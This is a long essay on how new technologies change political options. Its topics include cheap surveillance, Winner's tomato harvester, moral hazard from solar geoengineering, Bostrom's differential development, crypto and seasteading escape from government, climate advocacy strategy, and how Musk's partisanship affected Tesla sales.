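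Cheaper surveillance makes it practical for police to track many more people. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that American police spent $275 an hour to follow a suspect secretly by car, while a GPS tracker attached to the suspect's car cost about 36 cents an hour over 28 days. For the same money, police could track more than 700 people instead of one. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about such a tracker, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Cheap trackers removed that practical protection without any change in the law.

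The argument about which policies politicians can adopt applies equally to harmful ones. A leader who depends on a small winning coalition has more to fear from the people outside it, and so gains more from a cheap way to watch them. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full time, one for every 180 inhabitants, and had even more informers. Few governments could afford that many staff, but cameras and software can now do much of the surveillance.

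There is some evidence that facial-recognition cameras help authorities prevent unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets later led to less unrest in the places that had bought more of it. Authorities that buy cameras may also tighten control in other ways, so the estimate may overstate the cameras' effect.

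### Decisions that nobody voted on

New machines can also settle a political question before anyone votes on it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner gave the example of a tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. It cut costs by $5 to $7 a ton but sold for more than $50,000, so a grower had to harvest more than 7,000 tons to recover the cost. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s, about 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

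Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. Public researchers had long worked on problems that mattered to large farms, and the harvester was one result. Lawyers for farmworkers sued the university for spending tax money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their argument would end all research with any practical use. It won on appeal in 1989, long after most of the small growers had left the business.

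Congress played some part by letting a programme that brought in Mexican farmworkers expire at the end of 1964, after which growers quickly bought harvesters. But members of Congress were deciding about foreign labour, and few can have thought they were also deciding how many tomato farms California would have.

Sometimes an owner adopts a technology more for its political effect than for what it produces. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. According to Winner, they made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, and McCormick used them to get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone. Winner's most famous example is less reliable. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads, made the bridges over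 his parkways too low for buses to keep poor and Black people away from a public beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the parkways were closed to buses anyway and that other roads led to the beach.

Winner compared innovations to legislative acts, because both set a framework that can last for generations. People have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before they have spent money and formed habits around it. The effects of a machine can be harder to reverse than a law, which a legislature can repeal in a day. Restoring the 3,400 tomato farms lost to mechanization would take much longer.

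Winner also considered a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of politics. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command even in a democracy. If power companies used plutonium widely as fuel, governments might justify wiretaps and background checks as ways to stop terrorists stealing it. Supporters of solar power said it suited democracy better, but Winner thought this would depend on how people built and organised it.

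4TU.Ethics' *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) applies his question to coal and oil, drawing on the historian Timothy Mitchell. Miners and railway workers could halt coal-powered economies by striking, and they used this power to win the vote and shorter working hours. British miners' strikes in 1972 and 1974 helped bring down a Conservative government. By 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had enough oil, nuclear power and stored coal to outlast the miners. A country's fuel does not fully determine its politics, since Japan, China and South Korea also industrialised on coal without developing democracy in the way Mitchell describes.

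The British example shows why it is hard to test whether technology mainly adds options. Oil and nuclear power gave the government the option of sitting out a strike and took an option away from the miners. The answer depends on whose options we count, and there is no agreed way to weigh a large option against several small ones. It is safer to drop "mainly" and say that technology often makes new policies feasible, but also removes policies, as Weinberg thought the hydrogen bomb had done, and changes who gets to choose.

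### How an extra option can hurt its owner

An extra option can hurt a person when other people change their behaviour in response to it, whereas someone alone on an island can just ignore it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about negotiation. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled getting the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory.

In an example from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, so he would walk away, and a seller who sees this does best to accept $16,000. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more. Schelling's university, Yale, did not let instructors change a grade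 once they had recorded it, which protected them from pressure from students.

A government can suffer in the same way from being able to rescue a firm. Suppose a firm can act safely or take a risk that always ends in failure:

| Firm's choice | Government's response | Result for the firm | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None needed | 3 | 0 |
| Risky | No rescue | −5 | −10 |
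| Risky | Rescue | 5 | −4 |

If no rescue is possible, the firm compares 3 with −5 and acts safely, and the government loses nothing. Suppose someone then invents a way to rescue the firm. After a failure, the government will use it, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. The firm can foresee this, so it compares 3 with 5 and takes the risk, and the government ends up with −4 instead of 0.

The government could promise never to rescue anyone, but the firm has no reason to believe it. A cheaper rescue does not solve the problem either. If better technology reduced the cost of a rescue from 4 to 1, the government would end at −1, which is still worse than having no rescue available.

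Two changes to the example make the rescue less harmful. If the firm is unsure of being rescued, it takes the risk only when it thinks the chance of rescue is above 80%. The rescue can also be worth having if even a safe firm would fail more than 40% of the time. A government that couldn't rescue the firm would then lose more than 4 on average, so it would be better off with the rescue even though the firm is reckless.

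### Solar geoengineering and emission cuts

Many climate researchers worry that solar geoengineering would act like this rescue. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, probably with particles sprayed from aircraft into the upper atmosphere. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo sent up about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide, which cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius over the next two years. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites an estimate of $10 to $20 billion a year for a full-scale programme, compared with $1 trillion or more a year to cut emissions.

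Spraying particles does not remove carbon dioxide from the air. The particles disappear within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a programme stopped suddenly after several decades, the warming it had held back would arrive very fast, which researchers call a termination shock.

*Mirage on the Horizon* (Acemoglu and Rafey, 2018) models energy producers who are more likely to switch to clean technology if they expect high carbon taxes. The government cannot commit to a future tax, and it will choose a lower one once geoengineering has reduced the harm from carbon dioxide. Producers who expect this have less reason to switch. Under some conditions, progress in geoengineering therefore harms both the environment and people's welfare.

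Hartzmark and Shue are more optimistic. In their model, the prospect of geoengineering lowers the best carbon tax today by about 3.4% and raises the value of fossil-fuel companies by 6.5%. People are still better off with geoengineering, because it prevents decades of damage and a breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal often comes before anyone needs to spray. The model assumes a 0.5% chance each year that spraying stops for good, or about 22% over 50 years. If that chance is much higher and the losses are already heavy at moderate levels of carbon dioxide, geoengineering can leave people worse off.

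A lower carbon tax can be the right choice in such a model, because if each tonne emitted does less harm, it makes sense to spend less on preventing it. But the model's government always sets the best tax, while real governments have to deal with lobbyists. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will use geoengineering as one more reason to do too little about emissions.

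*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) reports an experiment on how people would respond, in which 104 people played a game for money. Each group of four had 200 tokens in total and faced a disaster that would wipe out any unprotected tokens they kept. Each token given to a common fund protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so 100 gave full protection. If four players with 50 tokens each give 25, they all keep the other 25, but each is tempted to give less and rely on the rest. In theory, selfish players would give 10 each and keep only 40% of their remaining 40, or 16 tokens.

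Forty-eight of the players had a second stage. If their group fell short of 100, any one member could use a free technology on behalf of all four. It would either save or destroy all their remaining tokens, and everyone knew the odds from the start.

| Chance that the technology works | Average given by a group | Groups that reached 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 78 | 8% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% |
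| 30% | 92 | 33% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% |
| 90% | 65 | 8% |

Players gave more when the technology was dangerous, contrary to the worry that it would weaken effort. They gave less only when it was 90% likely to work, and the drop was not statistically significant. Cherry and his co-authors think players may have been afraid of each other. When the technology was 50% likely to work, only about 15% of players chose to use it, but if four people decide independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will.

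The same team's newest experiment adds support to the worry. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. People again did more to cut emissions when it was available, but their efforts fell significantly as it became more effective and more predictable. Those who stood to gain most from it tended to cut back, while those it could harm did more. So geoengineering may encourage emission cuts while it is crude and frightening, and engineers may remove that encouragement as they improve it. However, the participants were playing for about $20, and their choices are a poor guide to what governments would do.

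Telling people about geoengineering seems to have little effect on their support for cutting emissions. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,509 Americans to read about geoengineering, cutting emissions, both or neither. Reading about geoengineering did not significantly change average support for eight climate policies, but it did make people less confident that technology could solve the problem without emission cuts. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* describes an experiment with 2,284 Americans that also measured real donations to climate charities and clicks on petitions, and it found no significant effect either.

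In an online discussion of the survey by Antoan and colleagues, Olaf Corry, who studies the politics of climate change, objected that public opinion does not decide climate policy. Most Americans already want faster emission cuts and have not got them. He argued that elites would probably make the decisions about geoengineering, and that they could use research on it to justify weaker targets whatever the public thought. This is a serious objection, since an oil company can influence policy by persuading a minister without persuading the average voter.

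The climate scientist Mike MacCracken replied that wind and solar power are now so cheap that he could not see countries going back to coal and oil. In the rescue example, this is like raising the reward for acting safely. If the firm earned 6 that way instead of 3, it would act safely even if it were certain of a rescue. A cheap substitute can therefore keep the prospect of a rescue from encouraging risk. Corry answered that old investments and lobbying still hold back the transition. MacCracken's reply is also weakest for the last part of the transition, where clean energy remains expensive and a government would gain most by waiting.

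Schelling's remedy would be to give up the option in advance. Campaigners for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement want governments to do this by refusing to fund, test or deploy the technology. But Schelling's buyer only had to bind himself, whereas geoengineering is cheap enough for any one of many countries to carry out alone. A government that expects millions of its people to die in heatwaves might go ahead regardless of what others had signed.

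### Choosing which technologies to develop

Some writers argue that technologists should be more selective because new options can be dangerous. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that vaccines and sensors that detect disease, for example, arrive before new biological weapons. He argued that bans may fail because someone will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial value, but that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He later applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, where he wanted methods of control to come first.

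In Hartzmark and Shue's model, only carbon removal can get rid of the warming that geoengineering hides, but geoengineering lowers carbon prices, which reduces the reward for inventing a way to remove carbon. In their baseline, this delays research on removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with 427 in the model's starting year. On Bostrom's principle, a government might therefore pay for removal research before it works on geoengineering.

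In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered a worse possibility, that some technology may destroy any civilisation that invents it. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one. As an example, he imagined that physicists had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with little more than glass, metal and an electric current. In fact a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium that few people can obtain, but nobody knew this until physicists did the research.

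He hypothesised that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself. He did not claim to know this was true. The danger comes from low cost, which is also what makes a solar panel politically useful. If one person in ten million would use such a bomb, governments would have to stop all 800 such people in a world of eight billion.

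Bostrom described a surveillance system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software looks for signs of an attack. He offered this as a thought experiment and warned that such a system could support a tyranny. A dictator could use it to find political opponents as easily as a good government could use it to find a bomb-maker, and it might remain in place long after the danger had passed.

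Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has looked for ways to protect people with less central control. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for speeding up the development of technologies that favour defence over attack. His examples include better indoor air filtering, early detection of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people check what they read. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people keep an unusual degree of local self-government. He also thought that people who disagree about what makes a good society can often agree on protecting everyone from disease.

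AI was one of his main reasons for writing, and he doubted that defensive technology would be enough against a superintelligent AI. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested making users and developers legally liable for harm. If liability was too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

What counts as defence is often unclear. A country with a perfect missile shield could attack its neighbours without fear of retaliation, and secure software protects criminals as well as their victims. Defences can also recreate the rescue problem, as when people build houses on a flood plain because there is now a dyke. Buterin's best examples avoid most of these difficulties. An air filter in a school, for example, protects the children regardless of anyone's intentions and can't be used to attack others.

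### Why early judgements go wrong

Choosing among technologies requires predicting their effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma this creates. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

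CFCs, for example, replaced refrigerator gases that could poison a family or catch fire. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley showed an audience that one CFC was safe by inhaling it and using his breath to put out a candle. A committee that wanted to favour protective technologies would probably have ranked CFCs highly. Chemists did not suspect that CFCs damaged the ozone layer until 1974, when whole industries already relied on them.

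A disadvantage of acting early is that legislators have little evidence to go on. When Florida and Alabama banned cultivated meat, nobody could yet know whether it would ruin ranchers, help animals or never sell.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be mistakes. Solar farms do well by this test, because a country can build them one at a time and stop whenever it likes. Solar geoengineering is harder to correct, because the longer a programme runs without emission cuts, the more dangerous it becomes to end it. A low starting cost doesn't show that a technology is easy to correct, since solar geoengineering is far cheaper to start than solar farms.

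The dilemma is less severe when people can foresee the harm. Researchers described termination shock long before any government had a spraying programme, but they know much less about how likely it is or how much damage it would do. Hartzmark and Shue want more research for that reason, and also because it might persuade a desperate country not to spray. Supporters of a non-use agreement fear that research would make spraying easier and more respectable, and create a group of experts and companies with an interest in going ahead.

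## Whether technologists should take part in politics

A technologist who has decided what to build still has to decide how much to do about politics. People in technology have mostly taken one of four courses:

1. Build and ignore politics: make the product and leave laws and elections to others.
2. Build to escape politics: make something that puts people beyond a government's reach.
3. Ask every party for support: argue for research money, early markets or faster permits without endorsing anyone.
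4. Back a party: give one side money, time or public support.

The case for abstaining from politics applies only to backing a party. Weinberg backed no party but still lobbied for federal money. A company can also combine several approaches, for example by employing engineers who never think about Congress and a lobbyist who focuses almost entirely on it.

### Leaving politics to others

Engineers usually know more about technology than about politics, which is a good reason for them to stick to technology. They also need to convince fewer people to sell a product than to pass a law. A company can sell a better battery to its first thousand customers while most of the country is indifferent, but a bill that falls one vote short has no effect. And a cheap product usually stays cheap after a change of government. Johannes Ackva, who runs the climate fund at the charity Founders Pledge, made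 a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, saying he expected solar power to remain cheap even if countries stopped cooperating on climate change.

But Ackva thinks many donors from the technology industry trust private effort too much. They often doubt that lobbying works and prefer to invest in companies, because the results seem more certain. His example was superhot rock geothermal, which would generate power from very hot rock deep underground. When people in Silicon Valley hear about it, he said, they often think first of funding a start-up. The start-up may then need drilling rules, public maps of where the heat is and a government willing to share the cost of the first plants.

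The history of solar power is the main objection to technologists ignoring politics. Engineers at Bell Labs made a working cell in the 1950s, but solar power became cheap only after governments had paid for research and created a mass market. In notes on a later interview, Ackva cites an estimate that a carbon price would have needed to be about $700 a tonne to help German solar power as much as the subsidies did. Engineers who improved solar panels in those years could ignore politics because other people were winning the subsidies. Like Olson's households, they could benefit from a campaign without joining it.

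Ackva goes further and argues that political choices explain most of the difference in cost between energy technologies. He thinks nuclear power might be cheap now if environmentalists had campaigned for it as they did for solar. A wind-energy engineer who replied to his notes thought this left out the nature of the product. Factories make solar panels in huge numbers, and each one is a chance to improve the process. By the engineer's rough figures, a megawatt takes about 2,000 solar panels but only 0.003 of a small nuclear reactor, so one reactor has the capacity of about 670,000 panels. An industry that makes that many panels doubles its total output more than 19 times after the first panel, but an industry that provides the same capacity with its first reactor has not yet doubled its output.

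Ackva answered that France built reactors in the 1970s about five times as fast as Western countries do now, with much the same technology, so the delays must come mainly from social choices. This explains well why reactors became slower to build, but it does not show that they could have become cheaper as quickly as solar panels did. Public money probably made solar power cheap because engineers had given governments a product that factories could keep improving. The history shows that solar engineers needed political help, but it does not show that the same help would have worked for every technology.

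### Building a way out

Some technologists have seen politics as the problem and tried to build a way around it. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, Timothy May (1988) predicted that encryption would let people trade and sign contracts without learning one another's legal names, which would make it much harder for governments to tax or regulate them. He read the manifesto at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks in September 1992. May expected governments to resist and thought many of their concerns would be valid. He foresaw anonymous markets for assassination, but believed nothing would stop the technology from spreading.

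Patri Friedman gave the fullest argument for this course in *Beyond Folk Activism* (Cato Unbound, 2009). Friedman, a libertarian who wants government to do very little, called the usual libertarian work of debating and publishing "an utter waste of time." He argued that humans evolved in small tribes, where a person could change a decision by persuading a few dozen others. In a modern democracy, the instinct to persuade leads people to argue about policies they have almost no power to change. Politicians respond to incentives, and technology can alter those incentives. Friedman's example was birth control, which he thought had done far more to slow population growth than campaigns for smaller families. Weinberg had used the same example in 1966.

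Friedman compared government to an industry that new firms can hardly enter, because starting a country requires winning a war, an election or a revolution. He proposed building floating cities at sea, which he called seasteading. A platform would be expensive, but cheaper than a war, and residents who disliked their government could detach their homes and float away. This would force governments to compete for citizens. He cited a survey finding that at most 16% of Americans held libertarian beliefs, which is too few to win elections but far more people than a floating town needs.

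Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, supported Friedman's project. In Cato Unbound's *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He hoped that people could escape politics through the internet, space travel or settlements at sea. PayPal's founders originally wanted to create a currency free of government control. But Thiel admitted that an escape into the virtual world might be "more imaginary than real", and he warned readers not to assume that technology alone would make them free.

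Governments can still reach the people who use these technologies, and their homes and bank accounts. Friedman himself raised this objection to May's plan, pointing out that people earn and spend most of their money in the physical world, where officials can tax it. Ilya Somin, an American law professor, objected to seasteading on similar grounds, because he thought existing governments or the United Nations could cite an international treaty to suppress a new state at sea. Friedman accepted that governments might interfere, but replied that any serious reform runs this risk. In 2019 Thailand's navy removed a couple's small floating home off Phuket. The authorities said it threatened the country's sovereignty, and the couple fled.

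People who want to escape politics tend to depend on it too. In Cato Unbound's *The Importance and Limitations of Groundwork* (2009), Friedman conceded that his institute had benefited enormously from earlier campaigning by libertarian organisations. Thiel later spoke at the 2016 Republican convention and gave about $15 million to help elect J. D. Vance to the Senate in 2022. Bitcoin, released in 2009, came closer than PayPal to the currency Thiel had described. But by 2024 cryptocurrency companies, partly because they wanted clear rules from Congress, were funding political groups that spent about $130 million on American elections.

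There is also a moral objection. If an inventor makes a tax impossible to collect, people lose whatever it paid for without the say they would have had in a vote to abolish it. The objection is weaker for a technology that protects something most people value, such as private conversation, than for one that helps the rich avoid paying for schools.

### Asking every party for support

Ackva's case for political advocacy starts from how much governments spend. In 2023 he put the world's climate spending at more than $1 trillion a year, including private spending that policy brings about, and climate philanthropy at around $10 billion. Donors who buy solar panels add a little to what others are already doing, but if they persuade a government to spend better, they can affect a much larger sum. For example, a $1 million campaign with a 5% chance of moving $200 million of public money to a neglected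 technology would move $10 million on average, or ten times its cost. Ackva does not claim that donors get a hundred times the result because governments spend a hundred times as much.

He also thinks that governments predictably misspend climate money by favouring projects that cut emissions at home and soon, even though a new technology may do most of its good abroad and decades later. He said that Germany could have cut its emissions more cheaply around 2000 by buying Russian gas than by subsidising solar panels, but that buying gas would have done nothing to make solar power cheap for the rest of the world.

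Advocates can help a young industry in ways that a single company will not. If one geothermal company pays to map hot rock, its rivals benefit too, so each would rather wait for another to do it. A charity can pay for the map or persuade a government to. Officials may also trust a charity more than a company that hopes to sell them something. After the 2020 election, Founders Pledge made large grants to the Clean Air Task Force and Carbon180, two groups that wanted more support for neglected technologies and carbon removal in the coming climate laws. Ackva was pleased with the laws that followed, but many groups had lobbied on them, so nobody can say how much difference these grants made.

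The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, argued for making clean energy cheap when most environmental groups wanted to limit or tax emissions. By its own account in Breakthrough Journal's *Solar and Nuclear Both Must Live. Energy Technology Fanaticism Needs to Die*, it called in 2008 for a very large public programme to bring down the price of solar power. It told conservatives that governments had long paid to develop new technologies, and told the left that a carbon price would achieve little while clean power was so expensive. It always wanted the subsidies to be temporary, and in 2020 it began asking Congress to phase them down for solar and onshore wind, but Congress greatly expanded them in 2022.

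Advocates who talk to every party may still be heard by only one. On the podcast, Ackva said that right-wing politicians had long talked about innovation and that people on the left often saw this as an excuse for delay, which made them suspicious of a good idea. An election can also hurt advocates who have not taken sides, because support for research can collapse afterwards. During President Trump's first term, Republican senators defended energy research budgets that he had proposed to cut. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in his second term, the administration cancelled projects and even funding that Congress had already approved.

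This work is fragile because a few rich people pay for much of it. Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy, which has no connection with the Breakthrough Institute, closed its climate programme in March 2025. Founders Pledge's climate fund then gave $3.5 million to help launch a new innovation group, according to a press report quoted in its *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025). The fund itself has received more than $178 million, according to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years*, including a recent $60 million gift from an anonymous donor who had also given heavily in the two previous years.

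### Backing a party

The best argument for taking sides is that the outcome of some votes in Congress depends almost entirely on which party wins elections. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, and Republicans later repealed much of it, in each case without any votes from the other party. Even an excellent presentation to both parties would probably have changed little in either case. An engineer who expected the 2024 election to decide the future of the electric-car tax credit had a good reason to care about the result.

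In Germany, the law that created a mass market for solar panels passed because the Social Democrats and Greens were in power, and the main opposition parties voted against it. Ackva thinks the early subsidies had more to do with Germans' love of renewable energy and dislike of nuclear power than with climate change. The people who built up the Green Party in the 1980s and 1990s therefore did a great deal for solar power, perhaps more than they would have done by lobbying every party equally. The Christian Democrats later kept the subsidies for several years, so a policy that begins as partisan can still last.

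However, a party may not help its supporters in return, and its opponents may punish them. Customers can punish a company too. Elon Musk took a bigger risk of this kind than any other technologist. Many buyers of cars from Tesla, the electric-car maker he runs, were Democrats. He bought Twitter in October 2022 and gave far-right users more freedom to post. He then spent about $300 million supporting Republicans in the 2024 elections and joined the Trump administration to lead its spending cuts.

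### What Musk's politics cost Tesla

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many sales Tesla lost, using monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles in American counties from March 2020 to April 2025. It compares counties with different shares of Democratic voters. The researchers reasoned that aging cars or excessive prices would put off Democrats and Republicans alike, so a much larger decline in Democratic counties would point to Musk.

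The simpler method extends the trend from before October 2022 in a straight line. Until then, Tesla was becoming steadily more popular in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. For every 10,000 vehicles on the road, monthly registrations in a wholly Democratic county would have gained about 0.15 each month on those in a wholly Republican one. Afterwards they would have lost about 0.05 a month. After two and a half years, that difference of 0.2 a month adds up to about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than the earlier trend implied. Sales of other electric cars and hybrids rose by almost exactly as much as Tesla's fell, which suggests that most of the lost buyers chose a rival.

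The other method compares Teslas with those rivals, so that a general rise in Democrats' interest in electric cars does not distort the result. When a buyer switches from Tesla to Hyundai, Tesla loses only one sale but the gap between the two groups widens by two cars, so the researchers halved the effect they found.

| | Straight-line method | Comparison with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla sales lost, October 2022 to April 2025 | 1.02 million | 1.26 million |
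| As a share of Tesla's actual sales | 67% | 83% |
| Extra sales of other electric cars and hybrids | 17% | 22% |

Both methods assume that Musk had no effect on Republican buyers. Gillingham and colleagues used an opinion poll to calculate that this assumption could make their estimates up to 8% too low or 5% too high.

Without these losses, Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.1 million cars a year in the United States, but the most it sold in any year was about 671,000, in 2023. Industry analysts who spoke to Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) doubted the figures. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned to sell even more than his estimate and had been building the factories to do it.

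The estimate for California is harder to believe. Using the straight-line method, the researchers estimated that Californians would have bought about 139,700 more zero-emission vehicles in the first quarter of 2025 if Musk had stayed out of politics. They assumed all of these would have been Teslas. Californians buy roughly 440,000 new cars of all kinds in a quarter, so Tesla would have gained nearly a third of the whole market on top of its existing share. A trend from Tesla's years of rapid growth probably could not have continued that long.

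New competitors could also explain part of the national result. Carmakers launched many electric models after 2022, and these would have appealed most to people in Democratic counties, where interest in electric cars was highest. The researchers' method would attribute some of those lost sales to Musk, so the loss may well be hundreds of thousands of cars instead of a million. Even so, the sudden change of direction is good evidence that his politics hurt Tesla. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025.

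The damage to clean transport depends on what the lost buyers drove instead, and the national figures do not separate other electric cars from hybrids. In California, where the researchers had less data, they found almost no switching to other electric cars or plug-in hybrids. This suggests many of the lost buyers there chose ordinary hybrids or other petrol cars.

### What Musk got in return

By the end of June 2025 Musk had left the government and was attacking a tax bill that would end much federal support for clean energy. Quartz's *Elon Musk renews his attacks on Trump's big bill* quotes him calling the bill a "massive strategic error" that would damage solar power and batteries. Tesla sells both, as Kolodny and Doherty note in *Elon Musk rips into ‘utterly insane’ Trump-backed megabill*. *Trump’s ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ may end clean energy credits* (Daly, 2025) reports that senators removed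 a proposed tax on wind and solar projects before passing the bill on 1 July, but kept the rapid end to the tax credits. Fast Company (2025) reported that Musk talked of starting a new party and that the president threatened to consider deporting him.

Musk had probably spent more on helping one party win than any other technologist ever had, but this did not save the credits. His public quarrel with Trump can't have helped. He had also said in 2024 that the government should take away subsidies and that this would only help Tesla, so Republicans had little reason to think his support depended on theirs for the credits. After the election he had little left to bargain with, because the Republicans already had his money and the Democrats had no reason to trust him. A donor who could plausibly support either party next time might have had more influence.

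This one unusual case does not show that partisan donations never work. Cryptocurrency companies spent less than half as much in 2024, gave to candidates of both parties and concentrated on a single issue. In July 2025 Congress passed a law they wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. About a hundred House Democrats voted for it. The law might have passed anyway, because Trump and many Republicans already favoured the industry. But Democrats had seen the industry spend about $40 million to defeat one of their senators in Ohio, which gave them a reason not to oppose it.

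### Whether organised support helps a technology

The 2025 tax law cut the credits for wind, solar and electric cars but largely kept those for "clean firm" power, such as nuclear and geothermal plants, which can run at any hour. Ackva and colleagues think organised support helps explain the difference. They report that many of the companies and communities that gained most from the wind and solar credits did not defend them. They also found that left-leaning environmental groups had received at least ten times as much money from donors as right-of-centre ones. Few groups could speak to Republicans as allies when the party took control.

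Founders Pledge funds right-of-centre climate groups and advocacy on neglected technologies, so this explanation supports its own strategy. The explanation is also hard to test, because Republicans liked nuclear power long before these groups had much money, and a technology they already like will attract conservative advocates more easily. To show that the advocates made a difference, researchers would need to compare technologies that were equally popular with Republicans but had different amounts of organised support.

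The Texas bills are better evidence, because oil producers and rural landowners who earned money from wind and solar power helped to stop them in a Republican legislature. These people stood to lose from the bills and already belonged to groups that Republican politicians listened to. They had not chosen a party in order to help renewable energy. A technologist may therefore achieve more by finding such people and bringing them to a hearing than by giving to their party.

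### A product or a campaign

Suppose a team can spend its money on either a campaign for a new law or a project to develop a clean product. The campaign has a 10% chance of success, and the law would cut emissions by 100 million tonnes a year for four years before the next government repealed it. The project has only a 2% chance of success, but the product would cut 200 million tonnes a year for 20 years. The project has twice the expected benefit:

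campaign: 0.10 × 100 × 4 = 40 million tonnes

project: 0.02 × 200 × 20 = 80 million tonnes

If customers can use the product only if the government grants permits, and the chance of that is 40%, the project's expected benefit falls to 32 million tonnes and the campaign becomes the better choice. The project is the better choice only when the chance of permits is above 50%. If the team could raise that chance from 40% to 70% by spending a little of its money on lobbying, the project's expected benefit would be 56 million tonnes, more than the campaign's.

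Other assumptions matter just as much. If a rival company would launch the same product five years later anyway, the project adds only five years of benefit, worth 20 million tonnes even without any permit problem. Backing a party can also shorten a law's life. If taking sides raised the campaign's chance of success to 15% but led the other party to repeal the law after two years instead of four, the expected benefit would fall from 40 million tonnes to 30 million. Politicians face the same trade-off between claiming credit for a policy and making it last.

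Nobody can tell a 2% chance from a 1% chance, but the project is worth half as much if the chance is 1%. The arithmetic is more useful for finding out which guess affects the result most. If a team learns that the result depends mainly on the permits, it knows to investigate them before hiring more engineers.

The example also treats every tonne of emissions as equally harmful. Ackva argues that a tonne does much more damage in a very hot world than in a mild one, so donors should favour work that would still help if climate policy failed. This argument supports choosing the product, unless a government hostile to climate policy would also refuse the permits.

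### What should decide the choice

For a young technology with no customers, research money and a first market usually matter most, and a technologist can ask every party for those. A subsidy for 1,000 solar panels lowers the cost far more when the industry has made only 1,000 than when it has made a million. *Four lessons from effective altruism that we can apply to climate change* (2022), from the Clean Air Task Force, similarly concludes that advocacy is more valuable for neglected technologies than for mature ones that already get plenty of public money. The Task Force received grants based on this reasoning, but the reasoning follows from the experience curve regardless of who benefits.

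Once a technology is mature, getting permits may be a bigger obstacle than getting funding. Ackva said in 2023 that permits and other rules were now holding back clean energy in the United States more than a lack of funds. Large environmental groups had opposed a deal on faster permits because it would also have helped some fossil-fuel projects. Developers who need permits and grid connections cannot ignore politics for long, unlike companies that can sell light bulbs or rooftop panels to anyone who wants them.

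How a technologist gets involved should depend on how partisan the issue already is. If both parties are open to a technology, a prominent supporter who joins one of them may turn the other against it. The Breakthrough Institute blames the 2022 climate law for making support for wind and solar power partisan, although Ohio's parties had been fighting over renewable energy for years by then. Once an issue is partisan, staying neutral gives less protection. A technologist can then back the friendlier party or look for allies in the hostile one, where fewer people are usually doing that work. But if no one in the hostile party can be persuaded and it is about to ban the product, the election may matter more than any laboratory work.

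Technologists should also consider what they can add. Few lobbyists can match a battery expert at telling a committee what a battery will probably cost in five years. The same expert may be no better than anyone else at choosing which candidate to support. Someone with a lot of money but little technical knowledge may do more good by paying for advocates. American law also limits the options, because charities can do some lobbying but cannot support candidates.

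The risk of taking sides depends heavily on who takes them. Musk was the public face of a company that sold expensive cars to Democrats. An unknown engineer who gives $500 to a candidate will not lose their employer any sales, and a company that sells transformers to utilities has few customers who care how its chief executive votes. Founders of well-known consumer brands usually risk the most by donating to a party, though they also have the most money to give.
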